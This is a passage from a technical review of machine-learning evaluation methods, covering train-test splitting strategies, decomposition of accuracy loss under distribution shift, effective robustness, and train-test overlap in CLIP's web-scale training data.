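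They checked this for the tagging data with a simple classifier that used common words. It could tell two sections of the Wall Street Journal data apart with 64% accuracy, and one of those sections from the Xinhua text with 69% accuracy. By this measure, the Xinhua text is only slightly more distinctive than another part of the same newspaper. However, they note that differences between annotators could explain the tagging result.

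They give no such figures for the books, where the largest drop occurred. The new sentences came from the Gutenberg collection, which includes many old books, and older prose sometimes has a word order that looks like a mistake today. Some of the drop on swapped words may therefore come from a change in style that a user would not consider ordinary.

The three samples from later dates are more convincing, because people usually apply a model to text written after its training data. Søgaard and colleagues measured the effect of time by training the same headline model on articles from 1994–1998 or from 1999–2003, then testing both versions on articles from 2004. They scored the output by how many of its word pairs also appear in the real headline. The model scored 0.161 with the older training data and 0.208 with the newer data, while copying the first sentence scored 0.110. With training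 data five years older, the model lost about half of its advantage over copying. One reason was that headlines increasingly used "US" instead of "U.S.", a kind of change that holding out long sentences does not imitate.

### Nineteen languages and two kinds of new test

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, judged random splits more favourably. They studied morphological segmentation, the task of dividing words into their meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". They trained four kinds of model using word lists from 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered. Each list had between 595 and 10,040 words.

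For each language, they set aside between 10% and 50% of the words as new test data. They divided the remaining words 9:1 into a training set and an evaluation set, either at random or by maximizing the Wasserstein distance between the word parts in the two sets. They ran the experiment once with new test words chosen at random and once with words chosen to be as far as possible from the rest. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the four models.

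| Choice of new test words | Split of the remaining words | Score on the split | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Random | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| At random | Wasserstein | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Far from the rest | Random | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Far from the rest | Wasserstein | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Random splits predicted the score almost perfectly when the new words were a random sample, while Wasserstein splits were too pessimistic. Both were too optimistic when the new words were chosen to be distant, but Wasserstein splits were closer, with an average gap of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for random splits.

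Both results follow largely from the design. A random part of a word list has the same distribution as another random part, so a random split has to give about the right score. The same method produces the distant test words and the Wasserstein split, which gives that split an advantage. Neither test used newly collected data, and Liu and Dorr acknowledge that all the words for a language come from the same domain. Their experiment shows that a split predicts performance well when its test set differs from its training set in the way the new data will, but not which kind of difference is common in practice.

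The Wasserstein split also predicted performance on the distant tests better than the gap of 0.09 suggests. The split removes a distinctive tenth of the words from training, which makes the model worse and lowers its score on the new test from 0.53 to 0.47. A developer could use the Wasserstein split only to estimate performance, then train the final model on a random portion of the words. The estimate of 0.55 would then be within 0.03 of the actual score, and this holds for each of the four models.

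Choosing the right split takes some knowledge of the new data. *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain* criticizes current methods for offering little guidance on which split to choose and no way to include what researchers already know about the data they expect.

### Splitting by date

In a time split, the model trains on older data and is tested on newer data. This suits drug development because chemists design new compounds using what they learned from earlier ones, so the new compounds partly resemble the old ones but are not a random sample of them.

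Sheridan (2013) compared three ways of testing models that predict a compound's biological activity from its structure. The reference was true prospective prediction, where the model makes its predictions before anyone has measured the compounds. Random splits gave an R² that was too high, while a dissimilarity-based split, similar to holding out whole classes of compounds, gave one that was too low. Time splits came closest to the prospective R², and Sheridan recommends using them in addition to random splits.

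A larger study of industrial data found broadly similar results. *SIMPD* (Landrum, Beckers and colleagues, 2023) used 138 datasets from drug projects at Novartis, covering about 158,000 compounds. It judged other splits by how closely their scores matched those on a time split, which tests on the latest 20% of compounds. Models generally scored higher on random splits than on the time split, and tended to score lower on neighbour splits, which test on the compounds with the fewest close relatives in the dataset.

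On some projects, however, even the neighbour split was too optimistic, including projects where the model did reasonably well on the later compounds. A dissimilarity-based split therefore doesn't guarantee a lower limit on future performance. It may not even make the test molecules less similar to the training molecules than a random split does. Reimer, Do and Green (2026), in *Chemical space separation*, found that scaffold and UMAP splits did not consistently do so on three of eight public datasets.

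### Imitating a time split

Public chemical datasets rarely record the order in which a project made its compounds, so Landrum and colleagues looked for differences between early and late compounds that recur across projects. In the median project, the later compounds had 9% more non-hydrogen atoms and 19% fewer benzene rings for their size. They were also usually more polar and harder to synthesize. The share of active compounds typically rose by 11 percentage points, so both the inputs and the mix of labels changed.

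Their method, SIMPD, searches for a split that reproduces these changes. It starts with a population of possible splits, then repeatedly recombines them and swaps compounds between their training and test sets. It favours splits that come close to eight targets. Four concern properties such as size, two the share of active compounds in each set, and two how tightly the test compounds cluster and how near they are to the training compounds.

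SIMPD's scores were generally closer to the time-split scores than random-split scores were, though still mostly too optimistic. The comparison somewhat favours SIMPD, because its general targets came from the same 138 projects, and for each project it received the true shares of active compounds before and after the cutoff date. Someone with an undated dataset would have to guess those shares. Landrum and colleagues also tried averaging the scores from random and neighbour splits. The average tended to be closer to the time-split score than either score alone, but they didn't pursue it because it has no statistical justification.

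### Does time add anything beyond dissimilarity?

In *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation*, Almendra and Falcao (2026) tried to separate the effect of time from that of chemical similarity. They used public data on 14 proteins, with 43,573 records of compounds that a model has to classify as strongly active or not. Their main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. They compared random test sets with sets from the latest publication years, then removed every test compound with a similarity of 0.60 or more to a training compound.

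| Test compounds | Score | Typical similarity to the nearest training compound |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Random, close relatives removed | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Latest years | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Latest years, close relatives removed | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The smaller size of the filtered test sets doesn't explain the drop from 0.72 to 0.48, since random subsets of the same size scored 0.73. Almendra and Falcao conclude that structural novelty partly explains why random splits overestimate performance, but that testing on later data reveals a further, larger failure.

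The last column of the table weakens the second half of that conclusion. The compounds from the latest years were much less similar to the training data than the random test compounds that remained after filtering. The filter removed about 86% of the random test compounds but only about 9% of the recent ones, because most of the recent ones were already below the threshold. A stricter filter might have reproduced more of the drop. The experiment shows that this filter cannot substitute for a time split, but it does not show that the passage of time itself lowers performance.

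Publication dates also don't reliably show the order of work within a project. Landrum and colleagues point out that public data combine papers from different groups, so the design of a later compound often has no connection to the earlier ones. A score of 0.19 may therefore understate how well a model performs when a chemist applies it to the next compounds in the same series.

### What a time split can't predict

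The case for time splits extends beyond chemistry. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) examines models that predict fuel use on a Canadian Coast Guard ship from measurements taken every second. With a random split, nearly every test measurement has neighbours in time in the training set, so the model only has to fill small gaps. Training and test scores were close for all six models on random splits. When the models were trained on the earliest 80% of the measurements and predicted the rest, the two scores diverged sharply for models built from decision trees. Repeating the random split ten times could not have revealed this, because each repetition still places neighbouring measurements in both the training and test sets.

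But a time split ignores the model's own influence on which data people collect, as Kearnes (2020) argues in *Pursuing a Prospective Perspective*. Suppose chemists made 100 compounds last year without a model. Testing a model on those compounds measures how well it predicts the activity of compounds the chemists chose. If they had used the model, they would have skipped some of those compounds and made others, perhaps ones whose activity it overestimated. A time split therefore measures how a model would perform if nobody used it to make decisions.

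Kearnes recommends using the model to help select compounds and then measuring the results. This tests the whole process, including the chemists' judgement, so a good result isn't due to the model alone. It is also expensive, and Kearnes accepts that splits of existing data remain useful for broad comparisons and as a check before paying for experiments.

### Making training and test data more alike

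In a small dataset, a random split can by chance put most of the unusual examples in one set, so some researchers try to improve on random splits by making the training and test sets more similar. *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train—Test Splitting Methods* (Tan and Grellois, 2026) proposes starting with a split that has the same mix of labels in both sets, then swapping examples with the same label whenever this lowers the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the sets.

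They compared this method with five others on 15 public datasets. To put the results on a common scale, they compared each split's MMD with the values from 50 random reshufflings of the same data:

similarity = 100% × exp(−max(z, 0))

z is the number of standard deviations by which the split's MMD exceeds the average MMD of the reshufflings. For each split, software then trained several kinds of model, chose and tuned the best, and tested it.

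| Split | Average similarity | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping to lower MMD | 89.0% | 0.874 |
| Random, same mix of labels | 80.2% | 0.866 |
| Random | 78.9% | 0.860 |
| Duplex | 30.0% | 0.849 |
| SPXY | 9.7% | 0.868 |
| Kennard–Stone | 6.9% | 0.865 |

Kennard–Stone picks training examples that are as far apart as possible and leaves the rest for testing. SPXY does this separately for each label, and Duplex assigns distant pairs of examples alternately to the training and test sets. All three aim to cover the full range of the data, not to match distributions.

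If z follows a normal distribution, random splits will average about 76% similarity by chance alone, so a similarity of 79% doesn't mean that random splits are defective. The swapping method makes the two sets more alike than chance would, which may make results from a single split depend less on luck.

The experiment can't show whether the resulting scores are better forecasts, because it includes no newly collected data and uses only one random seed. A higher F1 score isn't necessarily a more accurate forecast. Tan and Grellois argue that similar splits are more reliable because their scores agree more closely with one another, while those of Kennard–Stone and SPXY vary widely. On a dataset of brain recordings, Kennard–Stone gave an F1 of 0.70 when a random split gave 0.97. On records of heart failure patients, it gave 0.89 when a random split gave 0.76, though each test set had only about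 90 patients, so some of that difference could be chance. But the scores of similar splits would also agree if they all overestimated performance, as random splits do.

Matching the training and test distributions can still reward memorization, which is the worst fault of random splits. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of every example. Putting one copy in each half gives an MMD of zero, and a model that only memorizes its training data will get a perfect score. At best, a matched split predicts performance on more data from the same source. SIMPD instead makes the two sets differ in the way researchers expect future data to differ from current data, which is more useful when they know what that difference is.

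### Predicting a score and choosing a model

Deciding whether a model is good enough to use requires an accurate estimate of its score, while choosing between models only requires ranking them correctly, so the best split for one purpose may not be the best for the other. Suppose model A will score 80% on new data and model B will score 77%. If a split gives them 70% and 67%, both scores are 10 points too low, but A still ranks first. If another split gives them 78% and 79%, each score is off by only 2 points, but B wrongly ranks first.

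Liu and Dorr's results show a mild form of this conflict. They measured how often a split ranked the four models in the same order as the new test did, ignoring swaps between two nearly tied models. With distant test words, the Wasserstein splits predicted the scores better, but the random splits predicted the order slightly more often, in 78.7% of cases against 75.8%. With randomly chosen test words, the order matched in 91.5% of cases for the random splits and 90.3% for the Wasserstein splits. These differences are small, and because one model was the best in every language, usually by a wide margin, either kind of split would normally have led to the right choice.

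When two models score similarly, a random split can rank the one that does worse on new data higher. Søgaard and colleagues removed the part of their tagger that considers neighbouring tags together. This lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised its score on the Xinhua text from 0.927 to 0.930, a statistically significant improvement. They don't report the simpler tagger's score on the Wasserstein split, so the example doesn't show that a biased split would have ranked the two correctly. Adversarially filtered tests are a poor alternative because their rankings change with the choice of adversary.

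The order of models also changes between benchmarks in chemistry. In a survey of molecular property prediction, Li and colleagues compared published results on older benchmarks, which they describe as using scaffold splits, with their own results on a newer collection split by date. A network called AttentiveFP was near the bottom on most of the older tasks, but on the newer collection it was the best at predicting how quickly rat liver breaks down a drug and second best for human liver. They suggest that the stable rankings on the older benchmarks may partly reflect leakage between training and test data. But the two collections also contain different molecules and measure different properties, so we can't attribute the change in ranking to the split alone.

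## How can robustness be separated from difficulty when accuracy falls?

When a model's accuracy falls on new data, the data may contain more of the kinds of examples it already often got wrong, the correct labels may have changed, or the inputs may be unfamiliar. Often all three happen at once. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides one model's loss of accuracy among these causes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) instead compares the model with many others on the same two test sets. Both methods need correct labels for some of the new data.

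### Dividing one model's loss

Let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of input x in the training and test distributions. R_P(x) is the model's average error on x when the labels follow the training distribution, and R_Q(x) is its average error on x when they follow the test distribution. (To measure R_P, researchers use held-out examples, not the ones the model trained on.)

The standard approach, which *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes, has two terms. It changes the inputs first and the labels second:

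change in error = (E_Q[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_Q[R_Q − R_P]

E_Q[R_P] is the average of R_P over the test inputs. The trouble is that R_P doesn't exist for an input that never occurs in training. Cai and colleagues therefore add a stepping stone, a shared distribution S that contains only inputs found in both sets. They move from the training inputs to the shared ones, change the labels there, then move on to the test inputs:

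change in error = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The intermediate values cancel, so the sum is exact for any choice of S. The first term is the loss from harder but familiar inputs, the second is the loss from a changed relation between inputs and labels, and the third is the loss from inputs that are rare or absent in training. For the shared distribution, Cai and colleagues use:

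s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is zero if x is missing from either set and large only if x is common in both. If the two sets have the same inputs, S is identical to them.

Suppose there are only three inputs, a, b and c, and c never occurs in training.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training data | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Share of test data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Error under training conditions | 5% | 30% | – |
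| Error under test conditions | 5% | 35% | 50% |
| pq/(p + q) | 0.160 | 0.133 | 0 |
| Share of the shared distribution | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0 |

The error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10% on the training distribution and 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 35 + 0.4 × 50 = 35% on the test distribution. On the shared distribution, the error is 16.4% with the training labels and 18.6% with the test labels. Of the 25 points of accuracy lost, 6.4 come from harder familiar inputs, 2.3 from the changed relation between inputs and labels, and 16.4 from unfamiliar inputs (the figures are rounded).

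The two-term version would need a guess about the model's error on c under training conditions, which no data could determine. If that error were 50%, the inputs would account for 23 points and the labels for 2. If it were 10%, the inputs would account for 7 points and the labels for 18.

### Estimating the parts

Nobody can draw examples from the shared distribution directly, so Cai and colleagues reweight the examples they have. They use a domain classifier, the same tool that gives the proxy A-distance:

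1. They train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. With equally many of each, the ideal classifier gives x a probability of q/(p + q) of coming from the test set.
2. They weight each training example by this probability, and each test example by the probability that it comes from the training set.
3. They average the model's errors with these weights, which gives the two values on the shared distribution. The ordinary averages give the values at either end.
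4. They subtract each value from the next.

In the example, each training example of a gets a weight of 0.2 and each of b gets 0.67. Every 100 training examples include 80 a's and 20 b's, which then count as 16 and 13.3, the same ratio as in the shared distribution. Test examples of c get a weight of zero. If the two samples differ in size, a correction to the weights accounts for the difference.

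The method therefore depends on how good the classifier's probabilities are. If the classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, nearly every example has a tiny weight, and the estimates depend mostly on the few examples it can't confidently assign to either set.

### Jobs in West Virginia and Maryland

Cai and colleagues first tried the method on a shift whose cause they knew. They trained a model on US census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, but left education out of the inputs. The model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education.

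The decomposition attributed 6.3 points of the drop in accuracy to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, 1.4 to unfamiliar inputs and 0.8 to harder familiar ones. Only the first figure is large compared with its standard error of about 1 point. This diagnosis is correct, because the inputs left out education. Two people with the same inputs can have different chances of a job in the two states, since the one in Maryland is more likely to have a degree. When Cai and colleagues added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

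The method did not identify education as the missing information, so an analyst would have to work that out from knowledge of the subject. The diagnosis also depends on how the inputs are described. If they include education, the same difference between the states is a change in the mix of people, not in how their characteristics relate to employment.

### Unfamiliar inputs can also be hard

In another test, Cai and colleagues trained the model only on people aged 25 or under, then applied it to people of all ages. Its accuracy fell 17.4 points to 66%, and the decomposition attributed 17.2 of those points to unfamiliar inputs.

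But older people's employment may also be harder for any model to predict. Cai and colleagues expected this because most of the young people were still in school. A new model trained on more people of all ages reached 73% accuracy, recovering only 7 of the 17 points lost.

The rest isn't necessarily due to difficulty, though. In a related experiment, the training set included all ages but had too many young people. The first model scored 69% on the general population, and a new one trained on reweighted data scored 80%. If a model could also have reached 80% in the first experiment, unfamiliarity accounted for at least 14 of the 17 points lost. The third term shows where the errors are, but only retraining can show how many of them come from a lack of suitable training data.

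Cai and colleagues also warn that the border between the two input terms is partly arbitrary, because other shared distributions are possible. One alternative is proportional to the smaller of p and q, and another keeps p + q for every input whose two shares are similar enough. The table applies these alternatives to the example with a, b and c.

| Shared distribution | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs |
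|---|---|---|---|
| pq/(p + q) | 6.4 | 2.3 | 16.4 |
| Smaller of p and q | 7.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| p + q, if the smaller share is at least 20% of the larger | 4.4 | 1.9 | 18.8 |
| p + q, if the smaller share is at least 30% of the larger | 20.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

In the last row, unfamiliar inputs appear to cause no loss of accuracy, even though the model gets half of the c's wrong. The stricter cutoff excludes a as well as c, and the low error on a happens to cancel the high error on c. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions on real data weren't very sensitive to the choice, and they advise treating the two input terms as similar in practice. In the table, the sum of the two terms is much steadier than either one, at 20 to 23 points. But the border between them matters most for telling difficulty from unfamiliarity.

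### Satellite images

The method can also use a neural network's activations instead of the raw inputs. Cai and colleagues did this for networks that recognise land or building use in satellite images. The training images date from before 2013, while the test images date from 2016 or later and cover a different mix of regions.

They compared ordinary training with DANN, a method that trains a network to produce activations that look the same for old and new images. DANN should make the new images more familiar to the network, but the network was no more accurate on them than with ordinary training.

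| Points of accuracy lost | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar inputs | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Changed relation | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

DANN reduced the loss from the inputs from 7.4 to 1.7 points, but a changed relation between activations and labels added back nearly as much loss as DANN had removed. Suppose the new images show twice as many solar farms as the old ones. A network trained to make the two sets look alike could give half of the new solar farms the activations that used to belong to car parks. The distance between the sets would be small, but the same activations would now go with different labels. A small distance in a learned representation is therefore poor evidence of robustness, especially if the network was trained to make it small.

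The decomposition also compares only two distributions at a time, and it works only for scores that are averages over examples, which excludes F1. It fails when training and test data have no inputs in common, as may happen with splits that guarantee a minimum distance. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes a different definition of the change in labels for such cases and a way to estimate it from samples.

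### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues point out that more accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, so a high score there isn't necessarily a sign of robustness. In their example, model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the shifted data, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

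To decide what counts as robust, they ask what score one would expect on the shifted test from a model's ordinary accuracy. They plot many standard models, fit a line, and call the expected score β. The effective robustness of a model f is the difference between its actual and expected scores:

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

The line is straight only after a transformation such as the logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Suppose that under the fitted trend, the odds halve on the shifted test. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 66.7%. A model with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%.

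| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 points |

Effective robustness can rise even when accuracy on shifted data falls. If a new training method turned model B into model A, it would add 14 points of effective robustness but lower accuracy on shifted data from 76% to 75%. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that a method causes, which here is −1 point. They consider a method useful only if both measures are positive.

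This has happened with networks given adversarial training, which teaches them to withstand tiny changes designed to fool them. On a test of whether networks classify neighbouring video frames consistently, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points.

### What subtracting the trend removes

If a test is harder for every model by the same amount on the transformed scale, the whole line moves down and effective robustness doesn't change. For example, if a test cuts every model's odds of a correct answer to a quarter instead of a half, a typical model with 80% ordinary accuracy will score 50% instead of 66.7%, but its effective robustness is zero on both tests. The method therefore removes shared difficulty, such as the less clear pictures in ImageNetV2, the remade ImageNet test set.

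Effective robustness also removes unfamiliarity that all models share. If no model has seen a certain breed of dog and all fail on it equally, they all have an effective robustness of zero. Zero therefore means "as robust as the standard models", which may not be robust at all. Cai and colleagues' method would instead count the same failure as a loss from unfamiliar inputs.

Taori and colleagues partly address this by choosing shifted tests whose labels people have carefully checked. They argue that an ideal model would lose almost no accuracy on such tests. Progress was small by that standard. The best of the models they highlight on ImageNetV2 lost 7.5 points, when its accuracy on the original test predicted a loss of 8.6.

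*Accuracy on the Line* separates the two causes more directly. It tests networks trained on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10, on both CIFAR-10 and its remake CIFAR-10.2, so neither test set should be more familiar to them. Their results lay on a different line, closer to equal accuracy on both tests but still below it. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and the rest from pictures that are harder for current networks.

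Recent work supports taking ordinary accuracy into account. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on gradually increasing changes, larger models lost less accuracy, but model size no longer explained the improvement once the researchers controlled for ordinary accuracy. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern across tasks for language models. The models' answers were least consistent on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and most consistent on IMDB, where they only have to judge film reviews.

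Some researchers adjust for ordinary accuracy by dividing shifted accuracy by it. Under the halved-odds trend, this ratio is 0.83 for a typical model with 80% accuracy and 0.91 for one with 90%, so the more accurate model looks more robust even though both are on the trend line. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) found that the ratio and the distance from the trend line rank models identically when their ordinary accuracy is nearly equal, but can rank them differently when it isn't. In that study, networks that learned by imitating another network gained shifted accuracy during training, but more slowly than the trend predicted from their gains in ordinary accuracy.

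### Why the scores form a line

Effective robustness only makes sense if accuracy under shift follows a trend that can be subtracted. *Accuracy on the Line* tested more than 3,000 models and found very close linear fits for many shifts. R² was 0.996 from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, 0.991 from CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the model type, training length or number of training examples mostly moved models along the line.

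A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and each input is a point in d dimensions that equals yμ plus random noise of size σ. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply μ by α and the noise by γ, and move the centres of the two classes by a distance β (not the β above) in a random direction Δ. Then:

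Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is close to zero. Every classifier then lies near the same line, with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, an accuracy of 90% falls to 81.5%, and one of 80% falls to 72.2%.

This explanation holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. A model whose training data contained information about the shift can lie above the line. This fits the results of Taori and colleagues, who found that training on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNetV2 unchanged. Some models trained on much larger and more varied collections gained 1 to 2 points of effective robustness, but more data wasn't always enough. One network trained on 300 million pictures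 had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found large and uniform drops in accuracy across 60 shifts in vision and language, often with a precise linear trend. Miller concludes that sensitivity to shift is probably a property of the benchmark datasets. If so, new training methods are unlikely to remove the drops, but the evidence doesn't show which property of the datasets is responsible.

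### When the training data differ

The trend depends on which models and which ordinary test set researchers use. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that changing the ordinary test set can reverse which models look more robust. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC networks looked more robust when the ordinary test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet networks looked more robust when it was made from YFCC.

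The reason is that a network scores lower on an ordinary test that doesn't match its training data, so the trend predicts a lower shifted score, which is easier to beat. Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use one ordinary test set for each training source and fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(expected shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(first accuracy) + w₂ × logit(second accuracy) + b

The table shows the average effective robustness on four shifted tests in a comparison of ImageNet with LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web.

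| Training data | ImageNet as the only ordinary test | ImageNet and LAION tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −5.1 points | 0.0 points |
| LAION | +6.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Both | +3.3 points | +0.2 points |

An extra variable always improves the fit to the models used for fitting, so the better fit alone is weak evidence. Results on models that Shi and colleagues left out of the fitting are stronger evidence. For downloaded networks trained on LAION, the extra variable reduced the average prediction error from 22.6 to 2.6 points. However, these networks still scored 7.5 points higher than predicted on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

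The LAION networks may still be the better choice for someone who needs to classify drawings, because that person cares about the score, even if another test set could have predicted it. But the results rule out crediting the training method with a gain that comes from the data. The remedy also requires researchers to know what each model trained on.

### Shifts without a common trend

On some shifts, no line usefully predicts accuracy on the new data from ordinary accuracy. In Camelyon17, networks look for tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Among networks that were right about 95% of the time at the hospitals they trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Researchers can still compare networks with equal ordinary accuracy, but they can't predict how a typical one will score at the new hospital.

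Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also gives a poor linear fit, with an R² of 0.44. R² rises to 0.93 when the noise has the same covariance as the pictures, so it varies most in the directions in which the pictures vary most. This agrees with the simple model, in which the linear fit fails if the shift changes the shape of the noise and not just its size.

When a test set is adversarially filtered, accuracy on it may not rise linearly with accuracy on the original test set. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet were close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, every extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A single line through these results would make many models look fragile or robust merely because of how their accuracy compares with the ResNet-50's.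 So subtracting a trend removes difficulty that all models share, but not difficulty that comes from one model's mistakes.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that the trend can even reverse. One possible cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a network that relies on grass to recognize them will do well on the ordinary test and badly on cows at the beach. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also produce a negative correlation. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), spurious correlations made the trend moon-shaped instead of linear.

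Researchers can sometimes check whether models' accuracies on the original and new data lie on a line without labelling the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when they do, the rates at which pairs of networks give the same answer also lie on a line. But with spurious correlations, *Accuracy on the Curve* found that the accuracies and agreement rates each formed a moon shape, with the agreement rates higher. Using agreement to estimate accuracy would then give estimates that are too high.

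### Does the line come from the choice of tests?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reliably tests whether a model relies on spurious correlations. They show that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy shouldn't have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks do show one, so they probably don't test for reliance on spurious correlations.

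The objection is serious for effective robustness, because the method works best on shifts where models have the least opportunity to fail in different ways. The method is still useful, since many real changes may be of that kind. For example, models' accuracies on satellite images from later years follow the line closely, though nobody designed the images to produce that pattern. But a good result on such shifts is no evidence that a model will stay accurate when a shortcut stops working.

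A line can also result solely from averaging over different kinds of examples. Suppose 60% of the examples in a shifted test are ordinary, and a shortcut misleads the model on the other 40%.

| Model | Ordinary test | Ordinary cases in the shifted test | Misleading cases | Whole shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| D | 90% | 90% | 40% | 70% |

The model with the higher ordinary accuracy also does better on the full shifted test, as the trend predicts, but it does 20 points worse on the misleading cases.

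*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found such groups in widely used benchmarks. Its method, OODSelect, searches a shifted test set for examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse. The groups it found sometimes made up more than half the test set. Because the method looks for this pattern, finding some examples that fit would not be surprising. The size of the groups and the recognisable content their examples share are more telling.

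According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models for diagnosing chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, even though their average performance there was high.

Decomposing a single model's loss can hide the same problem, because an improvement for one group of patients can cancel a decline for another within each term. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* therefore looks for subgroups with large drops in performance and checks whether changed inputs or changed labels caused them. An expert first has to decide how large a subgroup and how large a drop would matter.

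## What can be measured when a model has trained on much of the web?

Difficulty-based and dissimilarity-based splits both require researchers to know the training set and be able to change it. For most large pretrained models, they can do neither. Developers train these models on much of the public web, often without disclosing the data, and outsiders can't repeat the training with some examples left out. If researchers hold out part of a public dataset for testing, the model may already have been trained on the whole dataset.

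A few large models have public training data, and experiments on them show how much overlap with the test data matters.

### Removing close matches from CLIP's training data

CLIP learns from pictures with captions and classifies a new picture by choosing the class name that fits best. It does unusually well on shifted tests, losing only about half as many points on ImageNetV2 as most ImageNet networks. To find out why, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained CLIP on these pairs. The resulting models roughly followed the same trend as ordinary ImageNet networks, so learning from language didn't explain the advantage. Their experiments suggested that it came from CLIP's more diverse training pictures.

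A model trained on diverse pictures might do well on a test because it learned more general features, or because its training data included pictures like those in the test. ImageNet-Sketch, for example, contains black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. Drawings are rare in ImageNet but common in LAION, the public collection used to train open versions of CLIP. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close match in LAION, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

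This difference doesn't prove that the similar training pictures help, because a typical sketch is probably both easier to recognise and more common on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the similar pictures and retrained CLIP. For each test picture t, they found its similarity to the closest ImageNet training picture:

s(t) = max over x in ImageNet of similarity(t, x)

They then took about 200 million LAION pictures and deleted every one whose similarity to t was above s(t). For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION picture whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. Finally, they added ImageNet itself, so that each test picture was exactly as far from the new training set as from ImageNet.

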